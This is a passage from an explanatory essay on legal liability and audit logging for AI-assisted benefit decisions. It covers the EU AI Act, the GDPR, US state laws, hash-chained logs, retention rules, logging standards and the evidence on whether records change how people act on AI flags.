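| GDPR after *SCHUFA* | The agency, if officers nearly always follow the flags without proper safeguards | The same, and officers have less reason to depart from a flag |
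| Product Liability Directive | Nobody, for a purely financial loss | Nobody, for a purely financial loss |
| California's AB 316 | No one may blame the software, but the developer may blame the officer | No one may blame the software, and the officer is harder to blame |
| Colorado's law | The deployer, if it fails to explain the refusal or offer a review | The same, and the developer if it concealed a known limitation |
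| NIST framework | Nobody, though it may be evidence of carelessness | Nobody, though it may be evidence of carelessness |

In Europe, the agency is the party most likely to be held responsible in both versions. If the screen showed 55%, the developer has a good defence under the AI Act, provided that the figure was accurate and the instructions explained it. The regulator would ask whether the officer had the training, authority and time to act on the figure. The Act is weakest if the developer never displayed the figure, which is also the version in which the officer was least at fault. The claimant then has to rely on the broad reading of Article 13, and the developer will reply that it declared an accuracy of 92%, as Article 15 requires.

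The GDPR offers her a better chance of compensation than the AI Act, because it lets people seek compensation for losses that an infringement caused. Her lawyer would ask for the agency's refusal rate on flagged claims. The agency would usually be responsible for the software company's part too, because the company processed data on its behalf. SCHUFA was in a different position because it ran its own scoring business. If a national law authorises the agency's automated decisions, the dispute would be over whether that law's safeguards were adequate.

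The Product Liability Directive would apply only if the refusal made her ill. A doctor would have to recognise the illness, and she would still have to persuade a court that a benefits tool lacks "safety" when it hides a doubtful flag. A breach of an AI Act rule would help her prove a defect only if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

In California she would need a legal ground for suing before AB 316 mattered, and public-body immunity might block a claim against the agency. A negligence claim against the developer could survive. If the screen showed 55%, the developer would tell the jury that the figure was, in effect, a warning to check the result. If the figure was missing, the developer would lose that argument and have to explain why it calculated a number but didn't show it to the only person who could use it.

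Colorado's law lists public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes a state agency. A private contractor that handled claims for the agency would fit the definition more easily. The agency or contractor could also argue that looking for undeclared earnings is fraud prevention, which the law excludes. If the law does apply, she gets an explanation and possibly a review by someone who must look at her payslips. Under the August draft, she would also learn the score if it counted as a score about her and was a principal reason for the refusal. She would have to sue under some other law to recover the $3,000.

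None of these statutes imposes a personal duty on the officer, whereas Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes an individual driver responsible from a defined moment. The officer's carelessness is mainly a matter for the employer. A manager could reasonably discipline an officer who saw 55% and refused the claim without a phone call, unless the agency had set a daily target that left no time for one. An officer who saw only the word "ineligible" and refused the claim acted on the result that the agency's own system displayed.

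The appeal that restored her benefit did not depend on any of this, because the tribunal only had to find that the earnings were not hers. To recover the cost of the move, she would need to prove what was on the officer's screen that afternoon.

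## Records that show whether a warning was seen

To prove that the officer ignored the 55%, the woman needs evidence that the software had calculated the figure before the refusal, that the screen displayed it, that the officer had that screen open, and that the officer then refused the claim without checking it. If she can prove only the first, she has shown that the agency's computers held a reason for doubt, but not that anyone disregarded it. Similarly, the analyst's note about the building in Minab does not prove that the approving officer knew of it.

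An ordinary document is sometimes enough to show that someone received a warning. The report that led to Robert Williams's arrest carried its warning in capital letters, so a detective who used the report could hardly deny having received the warning. But a warning on a screen disappears when someone closes the window, and the next software update may change the layout. Unless an audit trail recorded the display, a court can then rely only on people's memories.

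### One log entry, field by field

The table shows what the agency's log could hold about the refused claim, with invented details.

| Field | Sample entry, 4 April 2028 | Dispute it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its quality | Payroll record matched on surname and birth year; identity number missing | Whether bad data caused the mistake |
| Model version | 4.2.1, in use since 6 March | Whether an update caused it |
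| Score | 55%, calculated at 14:02:07 | Whether the system had signalled doubt |
| Threshold in force | Second officer needed below 50%; set by the head of claims on 10 January | Whether the case should have gone to someone else, and who decided that |
| Screen display | "Probably ineligible, 55% confidence"; image saved | Whether the agency showed the doubt or hid it |
| Viewer and time | Officer 217, 14:02:10 to 14:02:31 | Who could have read it, and for how long |
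| Action | Claim refused at 14:02:31; no check recorded | Whether the officer responded to the doubt |
| Reason given | "Undeclared earnings", chosen from a menu | Whether the officer weighed the doubt |
| Later outcome | Reversed on appeal, 14 September; earnings belonged to someone else | Whether the output was wrong |

The log needs separate fields for the score and for what the screen displayed, because a log that stored only the score would suggest that the officer had seen it. If the screen had displayed only "Probably ineligible", the same score would be evidence against whoever left it off the screen. The threshold also helps the officer, because it shows that the head of claims had already decided that one person could act alone on a flag with a 45% chance of being wrong.

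The viewing time is the weakest evidence in the log entry. Twenty-one seconds is long enough to read the screen but too short to call an employer, and the officer may have spent it looking at the claimant's address. Making the officer choose between "check first" and "refuse without a check" would give better proof that the officer noticed the uncertainty, though people soon learn to click through such prompts. The log is also weak evidence that no check was made, because the officer may have called the bank from a mobile phone.

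The outcome of an appeal arrives months later, so it needs a new entry linked to the old one. Many people never appeal, so a blank outcome doesn't mean the refusal was right. The agency would still need to recheck a random sample of cases to test its scores.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that no single log captures all of a decision shared by several AI agents. The same problem arises when organisations share a decision. In Dillon's case, one police force ran the search and another decided what to do with the result, so their records would need a common case number.

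### Why running the software again is not enough

If an agency has lost an entry, rerunning the same claim through the same software in court could produce an answer that the officer never saw. Yorke ran GPT-4o five times on the parliamentary questions with an unchanged set-up, and 5.42% of the questions changed topic at least once. Evidence can also be lost without anyone trying to hide it. Yorke's original experiment had 17 set-ups, but its raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and usable results survived for only eight.

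The record for a system that works in several steps needs one more field, for the random choices the software made. To find out which step caused a bad outcome, an investigator can change one step, rerun the rest and see whether the outcome changes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives a four-step example in which this test misleads if the software makes new random choices during the rerun. The outcome depends equally on a search result and on a later step that usually copies it, and the other two steps have no effect on it. Yet one of those two steps looks exactly as influential as the search.

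Reusing the original random choices fixes that, because the useless steps then have no effect. But in about one run in ten, the later step reversed the search result instead of copying it. The two influences then cancel out, so the search also appears to have had no effect, even though it helped decide the outcome. An investigator can recognise such a run only if the log contains the random choices.

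### How chained hashes reveal a change

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a chained log, the program calculates each code from the new entry together with the previous code:

h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂), and so on.

Suppose the refused claim is entry 2, and a manager later changes its confidence from 55% to 85%. An inspector who recalculates h₂ gets a code that doesn't match the stored one. If the manager also replaces h₂, h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

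A manager with full control of the log can still change an entry and recalculate every later code, which a computer does quickly. The chain therefore works only if someone else holds one of the codes. If the agency sends its latest code to a regulator every midnight, the manager can't alter or delete anything from before the last midnight without causing a mismatch with the regulator's copy.

Even then, the chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since the regulator received the code. It can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, that the log includes every case, or that a person read what was on the screen. If a fault left the screen blank while the log recorded that it displayed "55% confidence", the chain would preserve that false entry.

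*Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that stores hashes of each input and output, removes sensitive information before storage, and records the reviewer's identity, decision and comments. An inspector can use the hash of a photograph to check whether a picture that turns up later is the one the software analysed. But nobody can rebuild the picture from its hash, so a police force that kept only the hash could not show whether the face was in shadow.

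### Logging and retention under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring by the developer after sale and monitoring by the deployer during use. Article 19 requires developers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

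Six months is a short time to keep logs for a legal dispute. Police searched for Dillon's face before the lineup in January 2024 and arrested him in August. If they had deleted the log after six months, it would have been gone before he knew he had anything to contest. A deployer that deletes the logs of an arrest or a benefit refusal that early could have trouble arguing that the period suited the system's purpose, but the Act lets the deployer make that judgment first.

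These duties are among those the EU postponed to December 2027 or later. Mahale points out that if the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since August 2026, people can demand explanations for 16 months before anyone has to keep the logs that would support them.

The European Commission's *Article 12* lists what a log entry must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as a police search for a face in a database. The list covers the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't include the score, the other candidates or what the display showed. Police records may also not name anyone who verified the result, because countries can exempt police from the rule that two people must confirm a match.

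The EU AI Act does not expressly require a record of what the human saw. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, and proposes also recording oversight checkpoints and who was responsible for the final decision. That is good advice for a deployer, but the wording of Article 12 is mostly about how the system functions.

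Article 14, on human oversight, is a better basis for the argument. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the recording duty without proving that effective oversight of a decision was possible. If a regulator asks a developer to show that staff could interpret the flags, an image of the screen is the obvious evidence. Still, *Agentic process evidence* (2026) is right that keeping a log and providing for oversight are separate duties, and a developer could try to prove it provided for oversight with design documents alone.

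### The unfinished logging standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the details: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it and ties it to the AI Act. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that in June 2026 the international text had just reached the final-draft stage and the European one had gone out for comment. In September, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* was still listed as a final draft.

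The 2025 draft of the international standard allows for much of the sample entry. It mentions outputs, decisions and user overrides, and describes checks for data tampering. It gives screenshots as an example of a log entry but doesn't require them. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists user notifications and escalations during error handling among the information that logs must capture, along with user identities where privacy permits. A 55% flag is not an error when the software produces it, and the summary doesn't mention recording the display.

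The European draft is stricter about retention. Where harm is irreversible, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* would require logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could mean years for a missed cancer. But it defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify that the system was working as sold and within its intended purpose. A tool designed to calculate 55% and hide it would pass that test. A duty to record what the system displayed would fit better in the companion standard on human oversight, which was open for comment until 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

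Official guidance goes further than the statute in some respects. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), suggests logging the model's version and settings, its inputs and outputs, and any alerts. Its example of a face recognition system for staff attendance adds the confidence level and the people who verified the match. Its example of a promotion tool adds the justification for each decision. A developer that followed both examples would record most of the sample entry, but not the threshold, the display or the viewing time.

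### Kentucky's model policy

Kentucky requires police to have a written policy before they use face recognition. The state's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2023), which departments may adopt or adapt, provides for two trained examiners to compare the faces separately and for a supervisor to agree or disagree in writing. For every search, the department must keep:

- the photograph it submitted and a description of any changes to it;
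- a summary of the results, even if there were none;
- the best candidate image;
- any other information used in the analysis.

The policy sets no fixed retention period. Departments must follow the rules on evidence that favours the accused, the state's open records law and their ordinary retention schedules. Tying retention to the rights of the accused makes more sense than a six-month period, because a wrongly convicted person may need the record decades later. The weakness is that someone in the department has to recognise that a record favours the accused.

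The list also omits the similarity score and names only the best candidate. Willie Lynch wanted the other faces the software had returned. A department that followed this policy might not have those faces to give him unless an examiner had put them in the summary or used them in the analysis.

### Whether records change behaviour

Bernstein and colleagues' 2023 chest X-ray study came closest to testing whether such records change people's decisions. After a false alarm from the AI, five radiologists were 5.5 percentage points more likely to ask for an unnecessary scan when they believed the AI's result would stay on file (P = 0.03). The analysis left out a sixth radiologist, who doubted the cover story and hadn't noticed the instructions about keeping or deleting the AI's results.

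The fake AI also labelled four cancers as normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 26.7% when they expected the AI's result to be deleted and 33.0% when they expected it to be kept. With five radiologists and four cases, the difference between the last two figures is about one reading out of 20, which chance could easily explain (P = 0.13).

Changing the display had a larger effect on missed cancers. In another session, with the results still on file, the AI drew a box around anything it called abnormal. It drew no box on the four cancers, and the radiologists missed them 20.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the boxes on other images let the radiologists pay more attention to the rest, but the boxes always came in the final session, so practice may have helped.

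*Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions already keep AI findings on the images permanently. It also cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Also recording the radiologist's reason for disagreeing with the AI might reduce the pressure to agree, but nobody seems to have tested that.

There is little later evidence. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a pilot of a disaster-warning system that logged the time, model version and data sources of every recommendation. Lim reports that the logging raised trust among city staff, who rated it 4.4 out of 5, but gives no earlier rating for comparison. Higher trust also wouldn't show that staff used the system carefully, since staff who trust a system more may check it less.

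### Objections to audit trails

An audit trail can make the moral crumple zone worse. Officer 217's entry shows a name, a time and a click, while a manager's decision to hide the score or raise the daily target may leave no trace. The log should also include those decisions, with names and dates, and record workload. A court should know, for example, that an officer who had to decide 90 claims in a seven-hour day had less than five minutes for each. Even with these records, newspapers and managers can still blame the person nearest to the harm.

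People who must give a reason every time will start choosing the same one from the menu. The agency can require a reason only when someone acts on a doubtful output, and ask what they checked instead of what they thought. An auditor can verify an entry such as "Called the employer at 14:10". There is no remedy when someone gives a plausible reason that wasn't the real one, and people can now use a chatbot to write a different plausible reason for every case.

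Staff have good grounds to object to surveillance, since managers could use a log of every screen and pause to rank them. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging in about 32 person-hours. The log recorded which customer organisation used the system but not which employee, and the paper warns that identifying individuals could conflict with data privacy. An agency can replace names with codes, store the key separately and use it only after a complaint. It can also forbid managers to use the log for performance reviews. These measures reduce the intrusion but don't end it, because an investigator must still be able to identify the employee behind a code.

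The hardest objection to relying on logs is that the organisation with the most to hide usually controls them. Tesla held the crash data in *Benavides* while telling the victims' lawyers that it could find none. Courts can order disclosure, and under the EU's new product liability rules a maker that refuses risks having its product presumed defective. *Right to History* (2026) proposes giving people who run AI agents on their own computers a complete, tamper-evident record of what the agents did. A benefits agency could offer claimants something similar by printing a hash of the log entry, a code computed from its contents, on the refusal letter. The claimant couldn't read the entry from the hash, but could later use it to check whether the agency had changed the entry. An auditor could also compare the number of refusal letters with the number of entries to check for missing entries.

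None of this helps if the developer never built a log field to record what the software displayed. The court would then know that the software had calculated 55% but would have no record of whether the officer saw it. A judge could count the missing record against the company that designed the log, but neither the AI Act nor the published drafts of the logging standards expressly provide for that.
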